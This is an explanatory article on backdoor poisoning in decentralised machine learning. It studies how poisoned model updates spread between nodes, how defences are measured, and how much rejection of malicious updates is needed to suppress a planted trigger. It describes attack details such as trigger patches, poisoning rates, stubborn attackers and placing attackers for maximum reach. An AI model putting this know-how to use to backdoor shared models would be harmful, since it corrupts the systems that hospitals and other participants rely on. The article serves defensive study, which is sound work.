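# How many malicious model updates must be rejected to stop a backdoor in decentralised learning

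## How a backdoor spreads between nodes and how a defence is measured

Decentralised learning trains a machine-learning model on data that several parties hold and do not want to pool. Each party, or node, keeps its own copy of the model, trains it on its own data, swaps copies with a few neighbours and averages what it receives. No central server takes part, unlike in federated learning, where a server combines updates from many clients into one shared model. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, name healthcare, energy and finance as fields adopting decentralised learning.

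Averaging gives each neighbour some control over a node's model. An attacker can use that control to plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen output when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on other inputs. Honest nodes can reject updates that look malicious, but a detector usually misses some, so the defence's success depends on how much damage the missed updates do.

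### One round of training

Node i starts a round by training its model on local data for a few steps of gradient descent, the standard procedure that shifts a model's parameters (the numbers it consists of) so as to reduce its errors. It sends the trained model to its neighbours and receives theirs. Then it replaces its own model with a weighted average:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t)

Here yⱼ(t) is the model of node j after local training in round t. The sum runs over node i and its neighbours, and the weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1. The scheme goes back to *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). In that version a node averages before applying its own training step, whereas Biswas and colleagues train first.

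In the default network of Biswas and colleagues, sixteen nodes have three neighbours each and all weights are equal. A node therefore averages four models, its own and three others:

xᵢ(t+1) = ¼y₁ + ¼y₂ + ¼y₃ + ¼y₄

If y₄ comes from an attacker, the attacker contributes a quarter of the node's next model. In *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026), each node gives half the weight to its own model and divides the other half among its neighbours, of which there are ten by default. Under plain averaging, one malicious neighbour then contributes a twentieth of the next model. The same attacker therefore has five times as much direct influence in the other study as in *BackDFL*, before any defence is applied.

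### What the attacker plants

The usual test case is image classification, with a small patch as the trigger. Biswas and colleagues use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their trigger is a 3×3-pixel square in the bottom right-hand corner, which covers 9 of the image's 1,024 pixels. An attacker stamps the square on 30% of its own training images, relabels them as one target class and trains on the mixture. The resulting model classifies ordinary photographs correctly but assigns photographs with the square to the target class.

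Clean accuracy is measured on test inputs without the trigger, so it is a poor measure of whether a backdoor works. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, two attackers among sixteen undefended nodes raised the mean attack success rate to 99.8%. Clean accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 73.5% under an idealised defence that is given the attackers' identities and rejects only their updates.

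On CIFAR-10 the attack lowered clean accuracy more, by about 11 points, but a node in the network has no attack-free run to compare itself with. Low accuracy could also come from uneven data, because nodes often hold different mixtures of classes. Researchers imitate this by drawing each node's mixture from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions, in which a lower parameter makes the data more uneven. With the idealised defence in place, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66.6% with even data, 54.7% at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and 48.4% at 0.25, so uneven data alone can lower a node's accuracy as much as the attack did.

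An honest node that averages in a malicious model picks up part of the backdoor and passes it to its neighbours in its next update. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) reports that the attack achieved substantial success on honest nodes with no malicious neighbour after several rounds. *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (Pan and Tang, 2026) points out that the backdoor can move only one link per round, because models travel only between neighbours.

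### Why the attacker ignores its neighbours

If an attacker averaged its model with honest ones, as the rules require, it would dilute its own backdoor. The attackers in Biswas and colleagues' work therefore discard every model they receive. A example with one parameter and, for now, no local training shows the effect. Four nodes are all neighbours of one another, and every averaging weight is 1/4. The three honest nodes hold 0 and the attacker holds 8.

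After one round, each honest node holds 2. If the attacker averages too, it also holds 2, and the values stop changing. If the attacker keeps sending 8, the honest nodes move a quarter of the remaining distance to 8 each round, reaching 3.5 in the second round, about 4.6 in the third and about 7.5 by the tenth.

In research on how opinions spread, such a participant is called a stubborn agent. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) defines this as an agent whose opinion stays the same whatever the others hold. In *Robust Consensus in Distributed Networks using Total Variation*, Ben-Ameur, Bianchi and Jakubowicz (2013) proved that under plain averaging, if the influence of stubborn agents can reach every regular node, the final values depend only on what the stubborn agents hold. If there is only one stubborn agent, every node ends at that agent's value.

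Honest nodes also keep training locally on clean data, which pulls their parameters back from the attacker's value. Pan and Tang describe the outcome as a balance in which averaging dilutes the backdoor, honest training weakens it, and the attacker keeps injecting it. A model's behaviour also doesn't change linearly with its parameters, so a node that has moved halfway towards the attacker's value won't necessarily show 50% attack success.

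An attacker that ignores its neighbours' models risks detection, because its own model drifts away from theirs and a defence that looks for outliers can flag it. Biswas and colleagues found that this kind of defence works well when data are evenly distributed across nodes. It works less well on CIFAR-10 when the data are uneven, because honest models then also lie far apart.

### Counting what a defence does

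Four rates describe a defence, and papers do not always report the same ones. Suppose honest nodes receive 1,000 updates during training, 100 of them from attackers. The honest nodes reject 80 malicious updates and 45 honest ones. After training, a tester adds the trigger to 9,000 test images from outside the target class, and one node's model assigns 2,700 of them to that class.

| Measure | Count | Out of | Rate |
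|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | 80 malicious updates rejected | 100 malicious updates | 80% |
| False rejection rate | 45 honest updates rejected | 900 honest updates | 5% |
| Total rejection rate | 125 updates rejected | 1,000 updates | 12.5% |
| Attack success rate | 2,700 triggered images assigned to the target | 9,000 triggered images | 30% |

Papers also call the rejection rate recall or the true-positive rate, and the false rejection rate the false-positive rate.

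The total rejection rate is the easiest measure to misread, because a high rate can consist mostly of rejected honest updates, and a small change in the rate can accompany a large change in attack success. Biswas and colleagues tried several settings of one detector on CIFAR-10, with two attackers among sixteen nodes. About 14% of the updates that honest nodes received were malicious. In the recommended setting, nodes rejected 13.3% of all updates, mean attack success was 2.9%, and clean accuracy was 54.2%. In the strictest setting, they rejected 75.7%, including at least 61 honest updates in every 100 received. Attack success fell only to 1.1%, and clean accuracy fell to 45.3%. When the setting was laxer than recommended, nodes rejected 8.4% of all updates, only five points fewer, but attack success rose to 47.7%.

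Infected honest nodes complicate the count further, because an update counts as malicious here only if an attacker sends it. An honest node's update therefore counts as honest even when it passes on a backdoor the node has absorbed. A neighbour that accepts such an update lets the backdoor spread without changing the rejection rate, while one that rejects it raises the false rejection rate even though it has blocked the backdoor. Detection may also get harder as the backdoor spreads. Bouchiha and colleagues argue that once a node's own model is contaminated, the attacker's updates start to look normal by comparison.

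Relating rejection to attack success requires both figures from the same run. Biswas and colleagues report both for some of their runs. In their detector's recommended setting, the true-positive rate was 82.8%, the false-positive rate was 2.4%, and the mean attack success was 2.9%. BackDFL's main measures are accuracy, attack success and persistence, so readers have to infer from the outcome how many malicious updates were accepted.

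Persistence is how long a backdoor stays effective after malicious updates stop. Bouchiha and colleagues measure it by counting the rounds until attack success falls below a set level, such as 50%. A defence can do well on peak attack success but badly on persistence, or the reverse.

### The mean and the worst node

Federated learning has one shared model and so one attack success rate, but in decentralised learning each honest node has its own model and its own rate, and researchers must choose how to combine the rates. Gabrielli and Tolomei take the mean over honest nodes, as do Biswas and colleagues. Bouchiha and colleagues take the maximum.

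A defence can pass when judged by mean attack success across honest nodes but fail when judged by the worst node. Biswas and colleagues arranged sixteen nodes in a ring and made two adjacent ones attackers. Under their defence, a node that suspects a neighbour asks that neighbour's other neighbours to confirm the suspicion. For the two honest nodes next to the attackers, the suspect's only other neighbour was the second attacker. Attack success reached 48.5% on both of these nodes and averaged 5.7% on the other twelve honest nodes. The mean over all fourteen was about 12%, so if attack success had to stay below 20%, the defence would pass on the mean and fail on the worst node. In a better connected network with four attackers, the mean was 5.4% and the worst node was at 15.8%.

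The mean across nodes is of little use to a hospital that is the exposed node, but it describes the network as a whole, and a single badly placed node cannot dominate it.

Even the mean attack success rate depends heavily on where the attackers are in the network. Gabrielli and Tolomei placed five attackers among fifty undefended nodes, in a network with a dense core and a sparse periphery. The mean was 17.0% when the positions were random and 60.6% when they were chosen for their reach. They also tested a published defence that filters neighbours' models by distance, using one of the random networks from its original evaluation. Moving the attackers raised the mean from 39.2% to 99.8%, with the same number of attackers and the same filter. A defence may therefore appear effective partly because the attackers in its evaluation were badly placed.

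### Four things to do with a suspect update

The mildest form of refusal is to reject the update once. The node leaves that model out and averages the rest, scaling up their weights so they still add to 1. In the four-model example, each of the three remaining models then counts for 1/3 instead of 1/4. Rejecting the attacker therefore slightly increases the influence of any honest neighbour that already carries the backdoor.

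A node can also exclude a sender, permanently refusing all its updates after repeated detections. A detector that misses some malicious updates can still end the attack this way if it catches the sender often enough to trigger exclusion. But mistaken exclusions are also permanent, and an honest node may be shut out because its model has absorbed the backdoor.

Clipping limits the size of an update but still accepts it. One scheme that Biswas and colleagues tested measures how far a neighbour's model has moved since the previous round and shrinks any movement longer than 0.1 to that length. A movement of length 2 would keep its direction but lose 95% of its size. Clipping rejects no updates, so its rejection rate is zero and does not measure how well it protects against a backdoor.

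*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) studies auditing as a defence. A model owner hands out training steps one at a time to outside trainers, verifies about 10% of the steps and penalises trainers caught cheating. There is a single model and no averaging between neighbours. An attack counts as successful once its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, so the quantity of interest is the probability of reaching that threshold.

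### The question

The aim is to find the rejection rate that brings the attack success rate down to a chosen level, such as 10%, either on average across nodes or on the worst node. The answer will hold only for a given network, attack and distribution of data.

Rejecting three quarters of the malicious updates can weaken a backdoor by much less than three quarters. In the four-node example, suppose the attacker keeps sending 8 and honest training removes 5% of each honest node's value every round. With no rejection, the honest nodes settle at about 6.6. If they reject half of the attacker's updates at random, they settle at about 5.6 on average, compared with about 4.3 at 75% rejection and about 1.5 at 95%. The values stay high because the updates that get through arrive faster than honest training can erase their effect. If training instead removed half of the value each round, the nodes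 would settle at 1.6 with no rejection and about 0.5 at 75%, which is close to a proportional reduction.

These are invented numbers for one parameter, but real networks can behave like the slow case. With one attacker among sixteen nodes, Biswas and colleagues still measured a mean attack success rate of 55% at 50% rejection and 34% at 75% rejection.

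## One attacker among sixteen nodes: rejecting half or three quarters of its updates

Biswas and colleagues got the 55% and 34% figures by setting the rejection rate themselves. They knew which node was the attacker and made its neighbours discard a fixed share of its updates, while honest nodes accepted all of one another's updates. The test therefore isolates the effect of the rejection rate. A real detector that caught three quarters of the malicious updates would usually reject some honest ones too.

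The test used the default network, with three neighbours per node, and CIFAR-10 photographs at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The standard settings for these photographs are 160 rounds of training, with each node training on five batches of 64 images per round. Attack success is averaged over the fifteen honest nodes and excludes images that a model misclassifies even without the trigger.

Biswas and colleagues describe the rejection schedule as structured and periodic but do not give the details. The simplest such schedule would accept every second malicious update at 50% rejection and every fourth at 75%. Averaged over the cycle, the attacker's weight in a neighbour's next model falls from 1/4 with no rejection to 1/8 at 50% and 1/16 at 75%.

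Few updates are malicious to begin with, because only three nodes receive updates directly from the attacker. Over 160 rounds, the fifteen honest nodes receive 7,200 updates, including 480 from the attacker. Rejecting 75% of the attacker's updates leaves 120, which is less than 2% of all the updates that honest nodes accept.

### What each step of rejection bought

With no rejection, mean attack success passed 50% within the first 80 rounds and settled near 60%. The backdoor reached the attacker's three neighbours first, and attack success on them rose above 80%. It spread to the other twelve honest nodes later.

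| Rejection rate | Malicious updates each neighbour accepts in 160 rounds | Mean attack success | Fall in attack success per extra point of rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 160 | about 60% | – |
| 50% | 80 | 55% | 0.1 points |
| 75% | 40 | 34% | 0.84 points |
| 100% | 0 | 0.1% | 1.36 points |

The last row comes from a separate test of the idealised defence, with two attackers. With one attacker the result should be no worse.

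Rejecting half of the attacker's updates lowered attack success by about 5 points. Rejecting another quarter lowered it by 21, and rejecting the final quarter lowered it by about 34. If attack success had fallen in proportion to the number of accepted updates, it would have been 30% at 50% rejection and 15% at 75%. The measured rate at 75% rejection was more than twice that.

The 5-point drop could be mostly noise. Biswas and colleagues ran the same kind of network with two attackers and no defence, and reported a mean of 72.4% with a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three runs. Elsewhere they report 79.0% for the same settings. The two figures differ by 6.6 points, which is more than the apparent benefit of rejecting half the malicious updates.

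Noise is less likely to explain the 21-point drop, although the 34% is uncertain too. Attack success seems to vary more between runs when a defence leaves it at a middling level. Two other defences in the same study left mean success rates of 15.1% and 24.9%, with standard deviations of 11.0 and 12.2 points. The true mean at 75% rejection could easily be several points away from 34%, but it seems very unlikely to be close to zero.

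Saturation is one plausible reason for the flat start. When a model already assigns most triggered images to the target class, strengthening the backdoor can raise that share only a little, and weakening it slightly may have no visible effect. The attacker's direct neighbours, at over 80%, were probably saturated.

The schedule applied only to the attacker's three outgoing links, so honest nodes accepted every update from infected honest neighbours. A defence that also rejected those updates might do better at the same rejection rate.

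### When the attacker stops

Biswas and colleagues also tested how long the backdoor lasts without new malicious updates. The attacker poisoned an undefended network for 100 rounds, stopped for 80 and resumed at round 180. Mean attack success fell by only 30 points during the pause and rebounded quickly once the poisoning resumed. The mean had passed 50% by round 80 in the undefended run, so it was probably still at least 20% at the end of the pause, or about 30% if it had reached 60% before the pause.

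The paper does not specify whether the silent attacker sent clean updates or none. Clean updates would have helped the recovery slightly, so without them the backdoor might have faded even more slowly.

*SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of backdoor attacks that use several attackers, distinguishes an attack's persistence from its exposure, which is its success while malicious updates keep arriving. The rejection test measures exposure and the silent-attacker test measures persistence. Twelve of the nineteen studies in the review measure only exposure, because they report no period without malicious updates.

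A loss of 30 points in 80 rounds is fairly fast by the standards of federated learning. Lian and colleagues cite an attack that kept 79.5% success on CIFAR-10 after 120 honest rounds, and 57.8% and 99.5% on two other image collections. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on federated learning, includes a text classifier on which attack success stayed above 95% for 200 rounds after the attack ended. These results suggest that the slow fading is ordinary, but they come from systems that train one shared model, often with many attackers, so they don't show how long a backdoor should last in a network of sixteen nodes.

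Honest training does little to penalise this kind of backdoor, because ordinary photographs seldom have the attacker's square in the corner, and a model can keep its response to the square without making more errors on clean data. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) suggests a similar reason why some backdoors work better than others. A backdoor that responded to green cars worked less well than one that responded to cars in front of striped walls, possibly because green cars are closer to what honest participants train on, so those participants' updates are more likely to overwrite the backdoor.

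### Eighty rounds of fading and a gap of four

At 75% rejection, each of the attacker's neighbours accepts a fresh malicious update every four rounds. In the silent-attacker test, attack success fell by an average of 0.375 points per round, so four rounds would remove about 1.5 points:

30 points ÷ 80 rounds × 4 rounds = 1.5 points

The loss may instead be proportional to the current attack success rate. If 80 rounds halve that rate, say from 60% to 30%, then four rounds remove about 3.4% of its current value, or 1.2 points when the rate is 34%. On either assumption, each round of accepted updates has to restore only one or two points to keep the rate steady, and each accepted update again makes up a quarter of a neighbour's model. The next section calculates the rate at which these losses and gains balance.

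A neighbour would have to reject 79 of every 80 updates from the attacker, or 98.75%, to leave 80 rounds of honest training between accepted ones. Even then, honest training would remove only about half of a well-established backdoor in each gap.

If the three neighbours accept malicious updates in different rounds, the gap between accepted updates is also shorter for the network than for a single neighbour. A malicious update would then enter the network in three of every four rounds. Biswas and colleagues do not say whether the neighbours' schedules coincided.

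This comparison uses the average rate of fading over 80 rounds, but the actual rate may have varied. A rapid fall in the first few rounds followed by a slow decline would give the same average. Fading may also depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor. *STAIN-FL* (2026) reports that, in server-based experiments, backdoors took 250 rounds to settle below 25% success after sparse poisoning, but only 53 after continuous poisoning. If decentralised networks behave the same way, the silent-attacker test, which followed 100 rounds of continuous poisoning, understates how long a backdoor lasts when it builds up from occasional malicious updates that escape rejection.

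The amount of training in a round can also vary. Biswas and colleagues deliberately kept local work light, at five batches per node per round, so each node trained on 400 batches over 80 rounds and only 20 during a four-round gap. Nodes that trained on 50 batches per round might weaken the backdoor much more between accepted updates. This test did not vary the amount of local training, so the tolerable gap may be quite different in networks that train more or less per round.

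### How far the result carries

A periodic schedule assumes that the detector misses malicious updates at even intervals, which no real detector does. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) similarly distinguishes an attacker that appears every fixed number of rounds from attackers that the server selects at random. If neighbours rejected 75% of malicious updates at random, the average gap between accepted ones would still be four rounds, but a quarter of them would be followed by another in the next round. About one gap in eighteen would be longer than ten rounds.

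Real misses are likely to be even more clustered. In Biswas and colleagues' own detection system, decisions about an attacker in successive rounds had a correlation of about 0.31, estimated from only 643 pairs of rounds. With that correlation and a 75% rejection rate, another miss would follow a missed update 48% of the time. Because the backdoor fades over tens of rounds, clustering may not change mean attack success much, but it could still affect an individual node that accepts several malicious updates in a row. Biswas and colleagues report no test of random or clustered rejection.

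A more powerful attack can also succeed with fewer accepted updates. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, the attacker scaled up its update so that it would survive the server's averaging. A single accepted update then raised success on the backdoor task to almost 100%, though the success rate gradually declined afterwards. Ordinary data poisoning failed to plant the backdoor in one round. *Venomancer* (2024) varied how often an attacker took part in federated learning. When the attacker took part in only one round out of ten, attack success was still 96.5% on CIFAR-10 and above 90% on the three other image collections. This timing resembles a 90% rejection rate, although the attack and the network were different.

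Network size also affects the mean. With three neighbours per node, at most nine of the fifteen honest nodes can be within two links of the attacker, so at least six are farther away. In a much larger network most nodes would be far away, and Gabrielli and Tolomei found that a backdoor on a ring survives only within a limited number of links of its source. One attacker could therefore produce a lower mean in a large network while infecting its own neighbours just as badly. More attackers would raise the mean again.

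For the intermediate rejection rates, Biswas and colleagues discuss only the mean attack success over honest nodes. In the undefended network, attack success on the attacker's three neighbours was about 20 percentage points above that mean. If a similar gap remained at 75% rejection, attack success on those neighbours would be above 50%.

They also don't make clear which experiments they repeated. They state that all experiments use three random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run, but their detailed settings confirm this only for the main comparison of defences and a test of their detector's components. They report the 55% and 34% without a standard deviation.

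Rejecting most malicious updates is not always enough to stop a backdoor. In one network, three quarters were rejected and the backdoor still worked on a third of triggered images. This is a counterexample even if other networks do better, but it doesn't establish a threshold. Finding one requires knowing how attack success changes between the tested rates.

If rejecting more updates never helps the attacker, these results put only wide bounds on the answer for this network. Reducing mean attack success to 50% takes a rejection rate between 50% and 75%, and reducing it to 10% takes a rate between 75% and 100%. Linear interpolation between the last two rows of the table puts the 10% point at a rejection rate of about 93%, but the data don't show that the relationship is linear. Attack success might fall below 10% soon after 75%, or stay above it until neighbours reject 97% of the attacker's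 updates.

The results for the detection system in the same study do not show how periodic rejection would perform between 75% and 100%, although the system's own rejection rate lies in that range. The system excludes repeat offenders, so the malicious updates it misses do not keep arriving every few rounds, as they do under the periodic schedule.

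## A contagion model of spread and recovery

A backdoor stops growing when honest training removes as much of it each round as malicious updates add. Pan and Tang calculate this threshold by adapting the Kermack-McKendrick epidemic model of 1927, which divides a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people. In decentralised learning, honest nodes are the susceptible population, malicious updates carry the infection, and local training on clean data provides recovery. Recovery brings no immunity, so a node can lose part of the backdoor in one round and absorb it again in the next.

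### The update equation

Pan and Tang give each node an infection intensity, a number for how strongly its model carries the backdoor. If s(t) lists the intensities of all nodes in round t, the next round's intensities are:

s(t+1) = (I − Λ) W s(t) + u

The matrix W contains the averaging weights, so W s(t) lists the intensities after averaging. Λ contains the recovery rates, meaning the fraction of its intensity that each node loses per round, which is λ for honest nodes and zero for attackers. I is the identity matrix, so I − Λ gives the fraction that remains. The last term, u, is the injection, which is positive for attackers and zero for honest nodes.

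Suppose the recovery rate is 30% and every node averages four models with equal weights. An honest node at intensity 0 has two clean neighbours and one attacker neighbour at intensity 8. Averaging raises the node's intensity to 2, and training cuts that to 1.4. In the next round, a clean neighbour of this node averages 1.4 with three zeros, which gives 0.35, and training cuts that to about 0.25.

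Pan and Tang use a constant recovery rate to keep the mathematics manageable, but they acknowledge that backdoors in real neural networks fade in a more complicated way. Seddik and colleagues also assume that each honest step removes a proportion of what remains of the backdoor, but they let that proportion vary at random.

### Why the infection levels off

In the steady state, the intensities no longer change from round to round. Writing A for (I − Λ)W, the solution is:

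s* = (I − A)⁻¹u = u + Au + A²u + A³u + …

Each successive term is what remains of an older injection. For example, A³u is what attackers injected three rounds ago, after three rounds of averaging and recovery. The steady state is the sum of what remains from all injections so far.

The sum is finite only if old injections fade. How fast they fade in the long run depends on the spectral radius of A, the size of its largest eigenvalue. This is the factor by which the slowest-fading pattern of infection shrinks each round once injection stops. If every node recovered at 30% per round, the spectral radius would be 0.7, and a constant injection could build up to about 3.3 times the amount injected each round. At a recovery rate of 1%, the radius would be 0.99 and the build-up could reach 100 times that amount.

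Pan and Tang prove that the spectral radius is below 1 if honest nodes recover and influence can travel from any node to any other. To see why, suppose an infection could sustain itself without new injections. The most infected node can't be honest, because averaging can't lift it above the maximum and training then lowers it. An attacker doesn't recover, but it can stay at the maximum only if all the nodes that influence it are also at the maximum. Tracing that influence back eventually leads to an honest node, which can't be at the maximum, so the infection can't sustain itself.

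This argument fails if attackers ignore their neighbours completely, as they do in the experiments of Biswas and colleagues. Pan and Tang therefore have attackers give their neighbours' models a very small weight. If that weight is 1%, an attacker's infection intensity settles at more than 100 times the amount it injects per round, and if the weight is zero, the intensity grows without limit. Infection intensity in this model is thus only a relative measure.

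Ordinary epidemics have a threshold that this model lacks. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) gives the standard condition for a disease to die out on a network:

β/μ < 1/λ₁

Here β is the transmission rate, μ is the recovery rate and λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which nodes are linked. If every node has three neighbours, λ₁ is 3, so the disease dies out when the transmission rate is less than a third of the recovery rate. A vaccination campaign can end an epidemic by lowering the transmission rate below this threshold, without blocking every infection.

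Averaging weights add up to 1, so an infected node can't multiply its infection by passing it to several neighbours. The backdoor always dies out among honest nodes unless attackers keep injecting it. While they do, no rejection rate below 100% brings its steady-state level to zero.

### Distance from the attacker

A backdoor that travels one link per round also passes through one round of recovery per link. From this, Pan and Tang derive an upper limit on the intensity of an honest node d links from a single attacker:

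sᵢ(t) ≤ u(1 − λ)ᵈ × [1 + (1 − λ) + (1 − λ)² + … + (1 − λ)ᵗ⁻ᵈ]

The bracket adds up what arrives over time and is zero until round d. In the long run the limit approaches u(1 − λ)ᵈ/λ, so each extra link lowers it by a fraction λ, the recovery rate.

The proof also applies the honest recovery rate to the attacker, although attackers don't recover in the model. The limit can therefore fail when an attacker gives its neighbours' models almost no weight. For example, in a network of one attacker and one honest node with a 50% recovery rate, the honest node might weight its own model and the attacker's equally, while the attacker puts 1% of its weight on the honest node's model. The formula limits the honest node's intensity to u, but the update equation takes it to 50u.

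Fixing the attacker's intensity at 1 avoids the problem. The result is a special case of the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which describes people who argue but remain partly attached to their original opinions. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) writes that model as:

v(t+1) = (I − Θ) W v(t) + Θ v(0)

Θ contains each person's degree of stubbornness. An attacker is completely stubborn and starts at 1, while honest nodes start at 0 and return towards 0 at the recovery rate. *Intransigence or compromise* shows that every final opinion in a strongly connected network is a weighted average of the starting opinions, so honest intensities stay between 0 and 1.

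The effect of distance in this version depends heavily on the recovery rate. The figures below are illustrative and don't come from any of the papers. They assume a sixteen-node network with one attacker, in which each node has three neighbours and honest nodes reject nothing. Three honest nodes are one link from the attacker, six are two links away and six are three links away.

| Links from the attacker | Honest nodes | Intensity at 30% recovery per round | Intensity at 0.86% recovery per round |
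|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 24% | 86% |
| 2 | 6 | 7% | 80% |
| 3 | 6 | 4% | 79% |
| Mean | 15 | 9% | 81% |

With a recovery rate of 30% per round, the backdoor stays near its source. At 0.86% per round, which halves a backdoor in 80 rounds, it spreads almost evenly through the network, so being three links from the source gives a node little protection.

### How the model did in experiments

Pan and Tang tested their contagion model on networks of 20 nodes over 15 rounds. In one task, a language model sorted sentences from medical abstracts into five categories. In the other, a small image classifier recognised 43 kinds of German traffic sign. They calculated a theoretical infection level for each node and checked whether nodes with higher levels also had higher attack success.

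Agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, averaged 0.49 for text and 0.68 for traffic signs, where 1 means that two rankings match exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated. If there were no ties, the model put about 75% of pairs of nodes in the right order for text and 84% for traffic signs, compared with 50% for guessing.

These results support the model's account of where a backdoor spreads, but they don't test how strong it becomes. Pan and Tang assumed, rather than measured, a recovery rate of 30% per round, which would halve a backdoor's strength in about two rounds. A much lower rate could produce nearly the same ranking of nodes, because those closest to the attackers would usually still come first.

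They also varied the size of the malicious updates. Attack success on text rose smoothly as the updates grew. On traffic signs, where they tried sizes from 1% to 300% of an honest update, it jumped within a small part of that range. Above such a jump, an attacker could lose much of its influence with little change in attack success.

Pan and Tang's defence puts auditors on 20% of the nodes. An auditor feeds its neighbours' models random inputs, on which a clean model should have low confidence, and looks for overconfident predictions. It also checks how predictions respond to internal noise and whether a few neurons have extreme activations. These results change each neighbour's trust score, and the auditor averages only models from neighbours with high enough scores.

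Ordinary honest nodes don't audit. They put half the weight on their own model, 45% on neighbouring auditors and 5% on all other neighbours. This works only if every ordinary node has a neighbouring auditor, so Pan and Tang place the auditors to cover the network. In scale-free networks, where a few nodes have far more links than the rest, they also favour those hubs.

When 30% of the nodes were attackers, attack success fell sharply. Pan and Tang report one rate per network, averaged over three runs, but do not say how they combined the nodes' individual rates.

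| Task and network | No defence | Auditors placed at random | Auditors placed by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, scale-free | 59.4% | 28.8% | 9.9% |
| Text, equal number of links per node | 75.4% | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| Traffic signs, scale-free | 59.9% | 12.7% | 4.1% |
| Traffic signs, equal number of links per node | 72.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% |

Careful placement helped less consistently when there were fewer attackers. In the traffic-sign tests where every node had the same number of links, random placement did slightly better when attackers made up 10% or 20% of the nodes, though the differences were within the variation between runs. FLAME, an older defence that clusters updates to find outliers, reduced attack success more than the auditing defence in one of the four settings above. On text, with equal numbers of links per node, it cut attack success to 7.1%, but clean accuracy was 62.3%,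 compared with 68.8% under the auditing defence.

Pan and Tang don't report how many malicious updates the auditors rejected. The weighting rule also protects ordinary nodes without any detection, because it limits a neighbouring attacker to at most 5% of the weight. The experiments therefore support the defence as a whole but don't show how attack success changes with the rejection rate.

### Where rejection enters

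Suppose honest nodes accept a fraction a of malicious updates. If rejection only scales down the injection, u becomes a·u in Pan and Tang's equation, and the steady state s* becomes a·s*. Rejecting 75% of malicious updates would then lower the infection by 75% at every node.

Biswas and colleagues measured only a 43% reduction in mean attack success at that rate. One likely reason is saturation, which the linear model leaves out because it sets no upper limit on a node's infection.

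Treating a as fixed is another simplification. Gabrielli and Tolomei leave filtering out of their spread model because a filter's decisions depend on the attack, the local data and the models that nodes have already received. If malicious updates look more normal to a node that is already infected, as Bouchiha and colleagues argue, then a rises as the backdoor spreads.

Rejecting honest updates also removes links from the network, and Pan and Tang's analysis implies that nodes in a poorly connected network take longer to agree on a good model.

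### A worked example with sixteen nodes

A simpler calculation includes the ceiling and needs only three numbers. It is an illustration based on Biswas and colleagues' settings and is not a result from their paper. It treats the fifteen honest nodes as one well-mixed group with mean intensity x, and holds the attacker at 1:

x(t+1) = x(t) + aw(1 − x(t)) − f x(t)

Here w is the attacker's average weight in an honest node's next model when nothing is rejected, and f is the recovery rate per round. Accepted updates move the group a fraction aw of the way towards the attacker, and honest training removes a fraction f of what the group already carries. The gain equals the loss when:

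x* = aw / (aw + f)

Three of the fifteen honest nodes receive the attacker's updates, each giving them a weight of 1/4, so w is 3/15 × 1/4 = 0.05. If attack success started near 60%, the silent-attacker test fits a halving in 80 rounds, which makes f about 0.0086.

| Malicious updates accepted | Rejection rate | Calculated intensity | Measured mean attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 85% | about 60% |
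| 50% | 50% | 74% | 55% |
| 25% | 75% | 59% | 34% |
| 10% | 90% | 37% | – |
| 1% | 99% | 5% | – |

The calculation reproduces the general pattern, in which the first increases in the rejection rate do little to weaken the backdoor. With nothing rejected, the attacker strengthens the backdoor almost six times as fast as training removes it. Rejecting half the malicious updates reduces this to almost three times as fast, so the backdoor stays strong. Its intensity falls to 50% only when honest nodes reject about 83% of malicious updates.

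### Why the estimates are too high

The calculated values exceed the measured ones by 19 to 25 points. At the tested rates, only a small part of this gap arises because training ends before the steady state. After 160 rounds at 75% rejection, the calculated intensity is about 57%, 2 points below its final value. At 50% rejection or less, it is within 1 point of its final value.

Poor mixing explains a little more. The attacker's neighbours are more infected than the average node, so its updates add less there than they would elsewhere. Repeating the calculation with each node tracked separately, on the sixteen-node network used for the distance table, gives means of 81%, 69% and 53% at the three tested rates, which are 4 to 6 points below the well-mixed values.

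Most of the gap remains, and the likeliest explanation is that intensity and attack success are different quantities. The formula allows a check that requires no estimate of w or f. It can be rearranged as:

x* / (1 − x*) = aw / f

Halving the share of accepted updates should therefore halve the ratio on the left. If intensity and attack success were the same, the measured ratio would fall from 1.5 with no rejection to 0.75 at 50% rejection and about 0.38 at 75%. The measured values are 1.5, 1.2 and 0.5, so the first halving lowered the ratio by about a fifth and the second by more than half. Noise of several points could account for some of this, but an abrupt response like the one on traffic signs would produce the same pattern.

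The recovery rate may also change as the backdoor weakens. In server-based experiments with one group of settings, *STAIN-FL* found that backdoors decayed rapidly while their success was above 40%, then persisted for hundreds of rounds at lower levels. If the same happens in decentralised learning, an average over 80 rounds understates the recovery rate when attack success is high and overstates it when success is low. To match the three measured values, f would need to be about 0.033, 0.020 and 0.024, which is two to four times the estimate from the silent-attacker test.

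Such a slowdown would matter for a defence that aims for low attack success. Reducing attack success from 60% to 40% would be easier than calculated, and reducing it from 20% to 10% would be harder.

### Backdoors that barely fade

For some backdoors, f is close to zero. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) removed all attackers from a server-based system after 400 rounds and continued training on CIFAR-10. The backdoors from two older attacks, BadNets and Neurotoxin, faded gradually, but the one from EDBA, a newer attack that adjusts its trigger during training, stayed stable for more than 1,000 rounds. The most persistent backdoor in *STAIN-FL* never settled below 20% in the 919 rounds after its attack ended.

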